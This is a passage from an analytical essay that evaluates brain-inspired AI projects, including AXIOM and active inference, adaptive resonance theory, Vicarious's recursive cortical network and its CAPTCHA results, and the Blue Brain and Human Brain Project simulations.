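AXIOM won by a wide margin in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Heins and colleagues then gave the baselines ten times as many steps on Hunt and Gold. In Hunt, BBF eventually caught up with AXIOM's earlier score, but DreamerV3 made no progress. In Gold, both levelled off below AXIOM's score. These are impressive results for a program with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. But Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat both baselines in every game, which their own figures for Cross and Drive contradict.

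In its publicity, VERSES (2025) went further, announcing that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3 and learned 39 times faster. VERSES's white paper, *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM 'Digital Brain'*, gives the data behind the second figure. AXIOM needed an average of 3,175 steps to play competently, while DreamerV3 needed 24,207, or 7.6 times as many. Each DreamerV3 step also took about five times as long, and multiplying the two ratios gives 39. The average for DreamerV3 is very uncertain, because the white paper puts its computing cost at $25.54 with a standard deviation of $40.08.

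VERSES submitted the paper and code to a consultancy, Soothsayer Analytics, for an outside check, but this was not enough to settle the matter. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses' AXIOM*, reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 and got similar scores, except that DreamerV3 came out ahead in Impact, by 204 to 188. They measured an average of about 0.47 seconds per step for AXIOM and 1.03 for DreamerV3. Those timings would reduce the headline figure from 39 to between 16 and 17.

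Their report is presented as independent, but its cover lists the third author as a research assistant at VERSES. The company's press release lists the same person at Soothsayer, so the cover may be wrong. Either way, rerunning the same games can confirm that the code works, but not that the games were a fair test. The press release also quoted David Bray of the Stimson Center, a think tank. He had early access to the paper and praised how little data AXIOM needed, but he did not reproduce the results.

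### Did active inference help?

*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* argues that the problem with a unifying theory is working out which of its assumptions are responsible for its successes. AXIOM's ablations make that partly possible.

The information gain is the part of AXIOM's planning that most clearly comes from active inference, since any reward-seeking program would include the other term. Removing it raised the score in eight of the ten games and the total by 19%. Most of those differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the biggest, in Cross, is misleading because the player without the information gain gave up on crossing the road after a few collisions and lost very few points by standing still. The information gain seems to have made little difference in most of these games. Heins and colleagues expect it to matter more in games where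 rewards are hard to find, which is plausible but untested.

Merging clusters mattered much more. Without it, the total score fell by almost half, and the scores in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen, fell by about three quarters. The merging method, Bayesian model reduction, came from Friston's group, which had developed it for the statistical analysis of brain scans. Friston's mathematics therefore contributed to AXIOM's success as a tool for simplifying a model, not as a claim about how the cortex works.

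Most of the remaining credit probably belongs to the assumptions about objects that the designers built into the program. According to the white paper, the program assumes that the world consists of objects that keep their colour and shape, continue on their path until they hit something, and affect one another only when close together. The games follow these rules almost perfectly, because the same company designed the games and the program. When the researchers also set by hand how close two objects must be to interact, AXIOM's total rose from 712 to 935.

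AXIOM's assumptions can lower its score when a game changes. When the researchers recoloured every object halfway through a game, AXIOM often treated them as new kinds of object, and its score dropped until it had relearned them. Because people can read its model, the researchers could fix this in some games by making it ignore colour. The fix didn't work in games such as Fruits, where the fruit and the rocks have the same shape.

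None of the ablations removed the built-in objects, and neither baseline had them. Heins and colleagues cite several neural networks that represent scenes as objects, including OC-STORM, but did not compare AXIOM with them. Such a comparison, on games made outside the company, would show whether AXIOM's advantage came from active inference or from knowing about objects. They acknowledge the main limitation, which is that they engineered these assumptions instead of having the program discover them. They left harder games such as Atari and Minecraft for future work.

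AXIOM also provides little evidence about the cortex. The white paper matches its four parts to lobes of the brain, with the slot model as the occipital lobe and the transition model as the frontal lobe, but this is an analogy that nobody tested against brain recordings. A different design would have fit the principle equally well. A year earlier, VERSES's researchers had used the same principle to build a program with only discrete categories and less built-in structure. The predictive coding networks trained on ImageNet, which have no objects and no planning, can also be traced to it. When programs this different all count as implementations of one principle, the success of any of them is very weak evidence for it, as the flexibility explanation predicts.

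### ARC-AGI-3 and the end of VERSES's AI research

A harder test, ARC-AGI-3, was available. It is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player has to work out by playing, and it rewards players who need few actions. The test suits AXIOM's main selling point, and VERSES described Gameworld 10k as having "a direct, strong relevance" to solving it. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* (2026) records that in February the company told investors it was applying AXIOM to the challenge. VERSES does not appear to have published a score.

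Mainstream models made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3. *Tycho* (2026) cites a project report from that summer in which frontier models, with added software to help them play, scored about 99% on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on levels it completed. These models had learned from enormous amounts of data beforehand, while AXIOM started each game with only its built-in assumptions, so this is not a fair comparison of learning from scratch. The results do undermine the commercial argument for a new approach. Axios' *The road map to AI's next level could be nature* (2024) reported VERSES's claim that the methods behind ChatGPT would never lead to artificial general intelligence, but two years later systems built with those methods were learning new games from very little play.

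By then VERSES was running out of money. In November 2025 it arranged to sell shares and warrants for a notional C$14 million and cut staff, according to a company release carried in Stockwatch's *Verses AI arranges financing, plans to save on jobs* (2025). In January it cut its headcount by about half (Stockwatch, *Verses AI slashes work force in half*, 2026). In February VERSES (2026) announced that both founders had resigned for personal reasons. The company turned to software for managing investment portfolios, and Quartr lists its quarterly revenue that month as $417,932.

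On 18 June, VERSES (2026) said it would end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. It blamed limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed. Friston resigned as chief science officer. The president and the chief technology officer also left, after disagreements with the board, including over unpaid wages.

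A company can fail for many reasons that have nothing to do with its science, so the closure is weak evidence against active inference. It is somewhat better evidence about the resources explanation, but it doesn't settle whether that explanation is right. VERSES did run short of money, and AXIOM might have improved with more. But the company had worked on this approach for years and published more than 100 papers on it without showing that it worked outside small, tidy environments. AXIOM's code is available under an academic licence, so other researchers can still try it on Atari games.

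## Adaptive resonance theory and the recursive cortical network: complete models that stayed narrow

The free energy principle leaves nearly all of the design to the builder. By contrast, adaptive resonance theory (ART), from the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, and the recursive cortical network (RCN), from the company Vicarious, came with complete algorithms, and outsiders can download and run code for both. The programs work, but only on a narrow range of tasks, which suggests that missing steps are not the main reason cortical theories have produced so little AI.

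### Learning new things without erasing old ones

A learning system has to take in new information without losing what it already has. Networks trained by backpropagation, such as the vision transformer in the Monty experiments, do this badly because new learning changes connections that earlier learning also used. Grossberg, who introduced ART in 1976, proposed that the brain avoids the problem by controlling when learning happens. In ART, when an input arrives, higher cells send down an expected pattern. If the input matches it closely enough, the higher and lower cells strengthen each other's activity, which Grossberg called resonance. The connections change only when this happens.

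Gail Carpenter and Grossberg published ART 1, the first version for engineers, in 1987. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, set out its equations. Each category stores a pattern of features that are either on (1) or off (0). When an input arrives, the program first chooses the category with the highest score:

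choice score = shared features × L ÷ (L − 1 + features in the stored pattern)

Shared features are those that are on in both the input and the stored pattern, and L is a setting greater than 1. Dividing by the size of the stored pattern stops categories with many features from winning every time. The program then tests whether the winner is good enough:

match = shared features ÷ features in the input

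If the match reaches a threshold called the vigilance, the program learns by deleting from the stored pattern every feature that the input lacks. Otherwise, it rules out that category and tries the one with the next highest score. One blank category, with every feature switched on, is always available. It always meets the threshold, so an input that fits no other category starts a new one.

For example, the input (1,1,0,1) shares two active features with the stored pattern (1,1,0,0). With L set to 2, the stored pattern scores 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33, and beats the blank category, which scores 3 × 2/5, or 1.2. The stored pattern's match is 2/3, because it has two of the input's three active features. At a vigilance of 0.6, the program accepts the category and leaves the stored pattern unchanged, because there are no features to delete. At 0.8, it rejects the category and stores (1,1,0,1) as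 a new one.

Learning only deletes features from a stored pattern, so a pattern of 100 features can change at most 100 times, and the categories eventually stop changing however long the inputs continue. Learning is also fast, because a pattern reaches its new value after one exposure. ART 1 has a single layer of learned categories and uses no error signal, so it doesn't face the credit assignment problem. AXIOM's rule for adding clusters is similar to ART's, which Carpenter and Grossberg published decades earlier.

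### Uses and weaknesses

Engineers have put ART to practical use. In the early 1990s, a team at Boeing used ART 1 networks to group designs for aircraft parts by similarity, so that a designer could look for an existing part before drawing a new one. Carpenter and colleagues later used fuzzy ARTMAP, a version that learns from labelled examples, to classify vegetation in satellite images. ART suits such jobs because it can keep adding categories and people can inspect its stored patterns. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe about 50 versions of ART and praise their speed, modest memory use and suitability for parallel hardware. But their survey is a guide to the options rather than a comparison of performance, so it doesn't establish how often ART beat simpler ways of grouping data.

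One weakness of ART is that its categories can depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose the vigilance is 0.8. If (1,1,0,0) arrives before (1,1,0,1), their match is 2/3 and the program creates two categories. In the opposite order, the program first stores (1,1,0,1). The second input matches perfectly, because both of its active features are in the stored pattern, and learning deletes the last feature from that pattern. The program now has one category, but (1,1,0,1) no longer passes the test for the category it created, so showing it again would create a second one. This can happen despite ART's stability guarantee, which is only that the categories will eventually settle.

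Fuzzy ART, the most widely used version, reduces this problem by also recording which features are absent. The input (1,1,0,1) becomes (1,1,0,1,0,0,1,0), where the last four numbers are the first four with 1s and 0s swapped. The two inputs in the example then match on three of four active features whichever comes first, so they always get separate categories at a vigilance of 0.8. Longer series of inputs can still produce different categories when the inputs are presented in a different order, and Brito da Silva and colleagues list this issue among the field's open problems.

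Choosing the vigilance is another difficulty. Many methods for grouping data require the user to set the number of groups in advance. ART finds the number itself, but that number depends on the vigilance, which the user still has to guess.

ART 1 compares features position by position, which is a more serious limitation for vision. If each feature is a pixel, the pattern (1,1,0,0) and the same pattern moved two places to the right, (0,0,1,1), have nothing in common. Someone has to convert a photograph into suitable features before ART can make good use of it. Basic ART also assigns each input to a single category. Ten independent yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways, so a program that gives every combination its own category needs 1,024 categories, while a network that represents each property separately needs ten units.

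ART 1 implements the central claim of Grossberg's theory, that a comparison between expectation and input controls learning. But Brito da Silva and colleagues describe the theory as an account of how a brain "learns to consciously attend, learn and recognize patterns", and ART 1 has nothing that corresponds to consciousness. Its attention amounts to keeping the features that the input and the stored pattern share. In later work, Grossberg's group assigned different functions to the layers of the visual cortex and simulated how feedback between them joins separate edges into a contour. The popular versions of ART, however, contain no cortical layers and replace the gradual interaction of cells with a few lines of arithmetic.

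The underspecification explanation fits ART only in part. ART 1 is specified fully enough to program without inventing any steps. The theory's general principle, however, leaves open how to measure choice and match and how to change the stored pattern, and the 50 or so versions do these things differently. Engineers have a complete algorithm for sorting inputs into categories, but it covers only a small part of what Grossberg wanted to explain.

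### How the recursive cortical network reads a letter

Grossberg had also proposed that the visual cortex processes outlines and surfaces separately. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) cites that work as a forerunner of the recursive cortical network. Dileep George, who had worked on the first version of HTM, co-founded Vicarious with Scott Phoenix. The company started from the premise that the cortex is uniform. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* quoted the company's description of the brain as having "a single repeated element that happens over and over again in the neocortex".

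RCN nevertheless contains many assumptions specific to vision. Vicarious called them "scaffolding" and argued that evolution had given the cortex something similar. The most important is the separation of contours from surfaces. In the primary visual cortex, patches of cells called blobs respond to areas of colour or brightness, while the regions between them mostly respond to edges at particular angles. People can also recognise a banana in rainbow colours or a chair made of ice the first time they see one, which would be hard if they stored shape and appearance together.

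RCN represents contours with a hierarchy in which short line segments form corners, and corners form a whole letter or object. It represents surfaces with a separate grid, in which neighbouring patches are expected to look alike unless a contour runs between them. A program that has learned the outline of an A can therefore recognise a striped A without seeing striped letters in training.

To cope with distorted letters, RCN allows each part to move a little, an operation called pooling. But parts that move independently can break up the shape. If a curve has ten segments, and each can be in its usual position or one step to either side, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible arrangements, many with large gaps. RCN's lateral connections rule out combinations in which neighbouring parts don't line up. If neighbours can differ by at most one step, only 8,119 arrangements remain. The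 cortex has long-range connections between cells that prefer similar angles, which may serve the same purpose. RCN also keeps a separate copy of each segment's lateral connections for each larger shape that uses it, because a line may have to continue differently in a corner than in a curve.

Recognition works by message passing. Each part repeatedly sends messages to its neighbours and to parts in the levels above and below, estimating how likely each recipient is to be present. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) had used the same family of methods for HTM. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates message passing with three pixels that are all on and three features that might have caused them. Feature a accounts for the first two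 pixels, b for all three and c for the last two.

On the first pass upwards, every feature looks plausible, because every pixel it predicts is on. The features then send predictions back down and compete to explain the pixels. Suppose that each active feature adds a penalty of 1 and each unexplained pixel adds 3. The total penalty is 1 for b alone, 2 for a and c together, and 4 for a alone. The messages therefore settle on b, and a and c lose their support because b already explains their pixels.

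The same process helps with joined-up text. The letters "un" can contain a shape that looks just like an "m". The first pass may detect an "m", but feedback shows that "u" and "n" explain the whole image better. RCN needs this feedback for every difficult image, whereas the predictive coding networks trained on ImageNet did not need feedback after training. RCN is therefore a much more direct test of the idea that the cortex recognises objects by combining input with expectation.

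### Five examples per character

Vicarious announced in 2013 that RCN could solve text CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. It published no paper at the time. Critics wanted to see one before they accepted the claim, according to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*. Vicarious published the paper in *Science* in October 2017 and released a reference version of the code.

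Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reported that a single RCN model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A model adjusted for one CAPTCHA style could solve 90%. Security specialists consider a CAPTCHA ineffective if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reported that the reCAPTCHA result required only five training examples per character.

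The paper contrasted this with a deep learning system that had needed millions of labelled examples for one style of CAPTCHA, in a passage quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2017). Science Friday's *Could This AI Mean the Death of CAPTCHA* reported the researchers' claim that RCN needed about 5,000 times fewer training images than deep learning. On a different test, reading text in ordinary scenes, the figure was 300 times. RCN was also more accurate than the deep networks on that test, according to the abstract in George's *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*.

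Comparisons like these depend heavily on the baseline. Engineers who trained a system on millions of images may have had no reason to use fewer. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (December 2018), Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed trained a convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images, on a small dataset that Vicarious itself had collected. The dataset had 500 reCAPTCHAs for training, 25 of which they held back to check the network's progress, and 5,000 for testing.

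| Reader | Whole reCAPTCHAs read correctly | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| RCN | 66.6% | Five examples per character |
| Convolutional network, original images only | 78.3% | 475 complete reCAPTCHAs |
| Larger convolutional network, with distorted copies | 87.7% | 475 complete reCAPTCHAs and altered copies |
| People | 87.4% | None for this test |

The network received images at half the resolution RCN used, and Yousef and colleagues counted letters in the wrong case as errors, which Vicarious had not. Little more than a year after the *Science* paper, a conventional network had reached human accuracy on RCN's best-known test with hundreds of examples instead of millions.

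The comparison is limited because the network learned from complete strings in the same style as the test, whereas RCN learned individual characters and then read four styles with one model. Vicarious also found that a convolutional network trained on CAPTCHAs did badly after small changes to the spacing between letters, while RCN remained accurate. Yousef and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, so RCN may still have coped better with unfamiliar layouts, which is arguably closer to what people do. But training on stretched and warped copies, as the network did, is a simple way to teach the same kind of flexibility, and adding copies with altered spacing would have been easy.

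Vicarious had justified its choice of test with a remark by Douglas Hofstadter, who called understanding the letter A the central problem of AI. Hofstadter believed that a program would need full-scale artificial intelligence to handle letters as flexibly as people do. But a modest convolutional network read reCAPTCHAs with human-level accuracy, so that task requires much less. The CAPTCHA test was fair, with real images and a known human score, but success on it was weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

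CAPTCHAs have since moved on to sliders, icon matching and other tasks that involve using a web page. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), a general model that could see images and control a browser solved 39.3% of a varied set. A version of the same model solved 84.2% after extra training on worked examples of reasoning and actions, with no special treatment of contours.

### From contours to maps

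Vicarious put much of its later effort into industrial robots, which it supplied as a service. Alphabet bought the company in 2022. According to George, the robotics business merged with Intrinsic, another Alphabet company, and the research team joined DeepMind. The sale is weak evidence of how well RCN worked, because Alphabet also acquired a robotics business and experienced researchers.

George's research had meanwhile shifted from images to sequences. *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs* (2019) introduced a variation on the hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model in which a system moves between hidden states and each state produces an observation. Suppose the training data contain two sequences, A-C-E and B-C-D. After C, a model with one state for C predicts E and D with equal probability because it has no record of what preceded C. The cloned version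 has several hidden states, or clones, that all produce C, so one can follow A and lead to E while another follows B and leads to D.

Clones do the same job as the cells within an HTM column, but the model learns differently. HTM adjusts its connections as each item arrives, whereas a cloned model typically uses expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. This procedure estimates which clone was active at each step from both earlier and later observations, then updates the probabilities of moving between clones, and repeats both stages until the model stops improving. Later evidence can therefore correct an earlier guess, which HTM's rule doesn't allow.

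With actions added, the model can learn maps. A robot might be in a room where many floor tiles are the same colour. Two red tiles look the same, but walking north leads from one to a blue tile and from the other to a wall. The model assigns the two tiles to different clones, and the connections between clones gradually form a map of the room. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes a graph of this kind that can recover the structure of a space with 105 locations and only six tile colours.

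*Space is a latent sequence* (2022) used the model to explain the hippocampus, a structure outside the neocortex that is important for memory and navigation. This aim is more limited than explaining the whole cortex, and the model suits it well. *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (2023) made the maps reusable. When a program that has learned the layout of one room enters another of the same shape, it can keep the connections and attach new observations to them, which is much faster than learning the second room from scratch.

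*Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) applied the idea to language by treating each word or part of a word as an observation and "go to the next one" as the only action. The resulting model can reuse a familiar sentence pattern with new words. It offers an understandable account of how a language model might pick up a pattern from its prompt, but it is far from being able to replace a language model.

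Size is one reason. A model with N hidden states has up to N² possible transitions for each action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 items and 100 clones of each, N is 5 million and there are 25 trillion possible transitions. Most would have zero probability, and a good program could skip them, but only after learning which ones matter. Each state must also represent all the information the model retains about the text so far, so tracking three independent facts with 100 possible values each takes a million states. A transformer can store the facts in separate numbers and combine them when necessary.

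Natural images raise a different problem, because the clones need a limited set of distinct observations and a camera almost never produces the same image twice. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) converts each image into one of a fixed number of visual tokens before the clone model uses it. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means the clone model provides the map and relies on another component to process the images.

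### Back to the cortex

While at DeepMind, George returned to RCN as a theory of the brain. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues work out which cells might carry which messages. In their account, a column represents a feature such as a line at a particular angle. Cells in layer 5 combine the evidence into a final belief about whether the feature is present, and cells in layer 6 send predictions to the level below. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to and between areas of the cortex, handles the competition between explanations, in which one takes evidence away from another.

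RCN reproduces several visual effects without special adjustments. Given an image that makes people see edges that aren't there, it fills in the same edges, but only after feedback arrives from higher levels. This fits recordings in which cells respond later to illusory edges than to real ones. People also recognise an object more easily when something covers part of it than when the same part is missing. So does RCN, because it treats a missing part as evidence against the object and a covered part as unknown.

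These results are more informative than the loose analogy between AXIOM's parts and the lobes of the brain. Experimenters could, for example, test the prediction that attention to an object reduces particular layers' responses to background details. But neuroscientists already knew about the illusions and the layer 6 connections when the model was built to fit them. George and colleagues acknowledge that a computation could move to another layer, or from a neuron to a dendrite, without changing the algorithm. A failed prediction might therefore change the wiring diagram but leave the theory intact. They also present the model only as an account of the ventral pathway, the part of the visual system that identifies objects. The evidence that the model performs well on real images still comes mainly from the 2017 experiments.

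In February 2026, George left DeepMind to lead AI research at Astera, a non-profit institute co-founded by Jed McCaleb. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the work more than $1 billion over ten years. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, a co-author of the RCN papers, also moved to Astera to develop models that plan over long periods using several levels of hidden variables. George's group will work with a separate team, led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, that studies how the brain builds perceptions. The announced goals include continuous learning and working out which actions led to a delayed reward. The group could pursue these research goals with methods quite different from RCN.

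### Why neither reached photographs or language

RCN's assumptions fit letters unusually well. An A has much the same outline in any colour, and it remains an A when its strokes stretch or lean. A photograph of a dog is harder, because the outline changes greatly when the dog lies down, and the fur may be more informative than the edge. George and colleagues showed RCN separating the objects in a photograph, but a single example doesn't establish how well it handles photographs in general. Built-in structure is most valuable when data are scarce. Once engineers had millions of labelled photographs, they could train networks that discovered their own features, which made assumptions about contours less necessary and let the networks use other useful information in the images.

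Learning was the harder problem. RCN learns its contours and lateral connections with procedures designed for its structure, and George and colleagues acknowledge that learning complex models of this kind "remains a significant challenge". Recognition is also difficult because RCN's connections form loops, and no known efficient method guarantees even an approximately correct answer in such a network. George and colleagues found that a schedule for passing messages through the network, modelled on the timing of activity in the cortex, helped. But a builder who wants to add another kind of knowledge has to design new parts and check that the messages still settle, whereas with backpropagation they can usually add layers and data and run the same training procedure.

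ART never got as far as this problem because its basic form learns no intermediate features. Brito da Silva and colleagues list the divide between learning by matching and learning by reducing errors as unresolved. That divide probably explains much of ART's absence from modern vision and language systems, where many layers have to learn together to reduce one error. Both algorithms were complete, so programmers could run them without filling in gaps, but neither provided the general way to learn new representations that a theory of the whole cortex would need.

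Lack of resources is a weaker explanation for RCN's limits than for Monty's. Vicarious had venture capital and several years to develop RCN, and its researchers then spent almost four years inside one of the best-equipped AI laboratories in the world. They may have had little freedom to use that equipment on RCN, so lack of resources remains a possible explanation. No published experiment shows RCN improving with scale quickly enough to catch up with ordinary neural networks on photographs.

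George and colleagues offered a version of the benchmark explanation instead. They argued that general intelligence means handling many tasks with one model, and that on each task "we can expect a non-AGI solution to outperform it". RCN showed some of this breadth in 2017, since the same model could classify a letter, separate it from its background and fill in a hidden part. The argument is reasonable, but it also excuses a loss on any individual test. It was more persuasive in 2020, when most neural networks did one job each. Single networks now read text, describe photographs, write software and control robots, so researchers can no longer assume that a cortical model has the advantage in breadth. Its proponents would have to show that it can do a comparable range of tasks, or that it learns them from far less data than a conventional network tuned with equal care.

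## Blue Brain and Spaun: what large brain simulations could and could not do

Small budgets may have held back projects such as Monty, but Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project had supercomputers and hundreds of staff. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded Blue Brain in Switzerland in 2005, and it ran for almost two decades. He also founded the Human Brain Project, which grew out of Blue Brain and received about €600 million. Markram started from detailed measurements of cells, without first deciding what algorithm those cells might run. The theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith and his team at the University of Waterloo in Canada instead started with a set of abilities and worked out how simulated neurons could produce them. In 2012 they published Spaun, a model that could do eight different tasks.

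### Building cortex from measured cells

Markram became known for recording from pairs of connected neurons. In an interview for Friedman (2009), *Reverse Engineering the Brain*, he argued that a modeller who relied on theory would get lost among all the possible ways to build a brain, and that copying the one found in nature made the job easier. He planned to simulate one column of a young rat's cortex and then build up to the rest of the brain.

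Blue Brain's first supercomputer, from IBM, could simulate about 50,000 detailed neurons at close to real time. The human brain has 86 billion, about 1.7 million times as many. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quoted Markram as saying in an early interview that the project might not finish "in our lifetime". But at TEDGlobal in July 2009 he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, as Yong (2019) recounts in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*.

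Markram also told Friedman that the full description of the rat column would appear by the end of 2009. Markram, Muller and colleagues published it in 2015 as *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. They had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of the cortical area that handles sensation from the hind limb, and traced the shapes of 1,009 of them in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 types of neuron by shape, or 207 when they also considered electrical behaviour.

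Their program filled a block of 0.29 cubic millimetres with about 31,000 simulated cells, matching the density measured in each layer. It treated places where an axon passed close to a dendrite as possible synapses, then discarded candidates until the numbers agreed with measurements from real tissue. The finished block had about 8 million connections between pairs of cells, made up of about 37 million synapses.

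Markram and colleagues compared this model with experiments they had not used to build it, and did not adjust its parameters to fit each one. To imitate the flick of a whisker, they sent a pulse through 60 simulated fibres from the thalamus. Inhibitory cells, which suppress other cells' activity, generally responded first, as they do in living rats. However, fewer cells reduced their firing than in the real experiment. The model also reproduced short firing sequences that recur in groups of three cells, and the finding that some neurons fire along with the rest of the population while others don't.

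These matches depended on the amount of calcium around the cells. The researchers ran the tests near the calcium level at which the tissue switches between synchronised and unsynchronised activity. At a much lower level, the three-cell sequences disappeared. The model predicted this switch, and new laboratory experiments confirmed it. The reconstruction therefore contributed more to neuroscience than a repetition of the data used to build it.

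### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013, before the rat column was published, the European Union chose Markram's plan for a simulated human brain as one of two flagship research projects, each worth about €1 billion over ten years. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a secret jury of 25 experts, most of them not neuroscientists, made the choice.

The project was in trouble within two years. In 2014 its three-person executive committee, which included Markram, cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 800 scientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's science and management. A mediation committee of 27 scientists, two of whom dissented, agreed with the critics on almost every point. Scientific American reports that, according to the mediators, Markram belonged to every advisory board and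 also reported to them. It also reports that board members had funded their own projects. In February 2015 the project's directors replaced the executive committee with a larger board.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) puts its final income at €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The project had produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, a set of shared research tools called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing in a trial of epilepsy surgery. A panel of experts later gave the European Commission a strongly positive assessment, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, was less impressed and told the magazine that he saw "bits of the brain."

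The €607 million is a poor estimate of the cost of trying to simulate the cortex, because much of it paid for maps, medical research and computing tools. Blue Brain, which had separate Swiss funding, is a better test of what resources can achieve. It closed at the end of 2024, having completed its mission according to the *Blue Brain Project* page of EPFL, the Swiss institute that hosted it. EPFL counts more than 18 million lines of code from the project. Its *Press Resources* page lists more than 350 employees over the project's life and 70 million modelled neurons, over 2,000 times as many as in the 2015 column. Neither page lists a task that the simulated tissue learned to do.

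### Why the simulated tissue performed no task

Markram told Yong in 2019 that he had never set out to make an artificial intelligence, and that the simulation was meant as a test bed where scientists could try out ideas without experimenting on animals. This is a fair description of the 2015 paper, but it is harder to reconcile with his earlier promises, such as robots with cognitive skills and a hologram that would address the TED audience. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay objected that even the case for a test bed was circular, since researchers would need very advanced ideas about the brain before they could build a simulation good enough to test them.

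The first problem for someone building AI is that Blue Brain's connections matched real tissue only on average. Suppose a cell should fire when sound A is louder than sound B. It needs a connection of strength 1 from A and one of strength −1 from B. If A has a loudness of 5 and B of 3, the total is 2, and the cell fires. With the two strengths swapped, the total is −2 and the cell stays silent. Both arrangements have the same average strength and spread, so a modeller who knows only those statistics can't tell which one makes the cell fire when A is louder.

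Markram and colleagues built their circuit seven times from the same data, with different connections between individual neurons each time, and its overall anatomy barely changed. That consistency is reassuring in an anatomical model, but rebuilding a circuit this way would destroy any skill that depends on particular connections.

A living rat gets its particular connections from development and experience. The 2015 model left out plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that allow learning, and neuromodulation, the effect of chemicals such as dopamine on whole groups of cells. It also had no objective. Even with plasticity, the simulated tissue would have had no signal indicating which responses were right, because it received artificial pulses and had no muscles to move or rewards to gain.

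The researchers came closest to giving the simulation a task when they tested whether single cells responded differently to stimulation at two points. Many cells in layer 5 did when the points were 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. But the researchers detected the difference with a statistical test, and no part of the simulated tissue used it.

A much less detailed simulation could learn when it had a body and a reward. Friedman describes Darwin VII, a robot from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's group, which picked up blocks marked with stripes or spots. Blocks with one of the patterns conducted electricity well, which the designers treated as a pleasant taste. Each "taste" strengthened the connections that had led to it, and the robot eventually picked up only that kind of block. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project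 that would also train its model, using data that scientists plan to collect over five years.

### How much biological detail does a simulation need?

In 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, with a billion neurons that were much simpler than Blue Brain's. Markram called the simulation a scam in a message to IBM's chief technology officer, which he copied to reporters. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung responded to the accusation by questioning Markram's own work. He argued that Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion of success, so nobody could tell whether added detail was bringing it closer to a real brain.

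Seung also doubted that chance contacts between axons and dendrites could predict the wiring. The 2015 model partly addressed this objection, because its method of discarding connections gave results comparable to a new electron microscope study of how many synapses connect each pair of cells. But knowing the wiring would not have been enough to simulate a brain. Biologists had mapped the connections between the 300 or so neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but Seung noted that nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system, partly for lack of good models of the individual cells.

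Markram and colleagues defended their approach by pointing out that simpler models had not explained why cortical cells and synapses are so varied. Their calcium result partly supports them, because it depended on different kinds of synapse responding differently to calcium. Critics replied that most of the detail was unnecessary for understanding what the circuit computes. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, quotes the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini making this argument in 2014. He also quotes reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration, who thought that a much smaller part of the model would probably have given the same results.

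How much biological detail a brain simulation needs depends on its purpose. A researcher studying a drug that blocks one kind of ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles into a cell) needs a model with ion channels, but a programmer who wants software to recognise digits does not.

### Spaun: choosing the function first

Eliasmith's team used simple model neurons that communicate in spikes, the brief electrical pulses real neurons send. A group of these neurons represents a vector, or list of numbers, which is the model's basic unit of information. In the simplest case, the group represents a single number x between −1 and 1. One neuron fires at 50 + 50x spikes a second, and another at 50 − 50x. When x is 0.4, they fire at 70 and 30. Subtracting 30 from 70 and dividing by 100 recovers 0.4.

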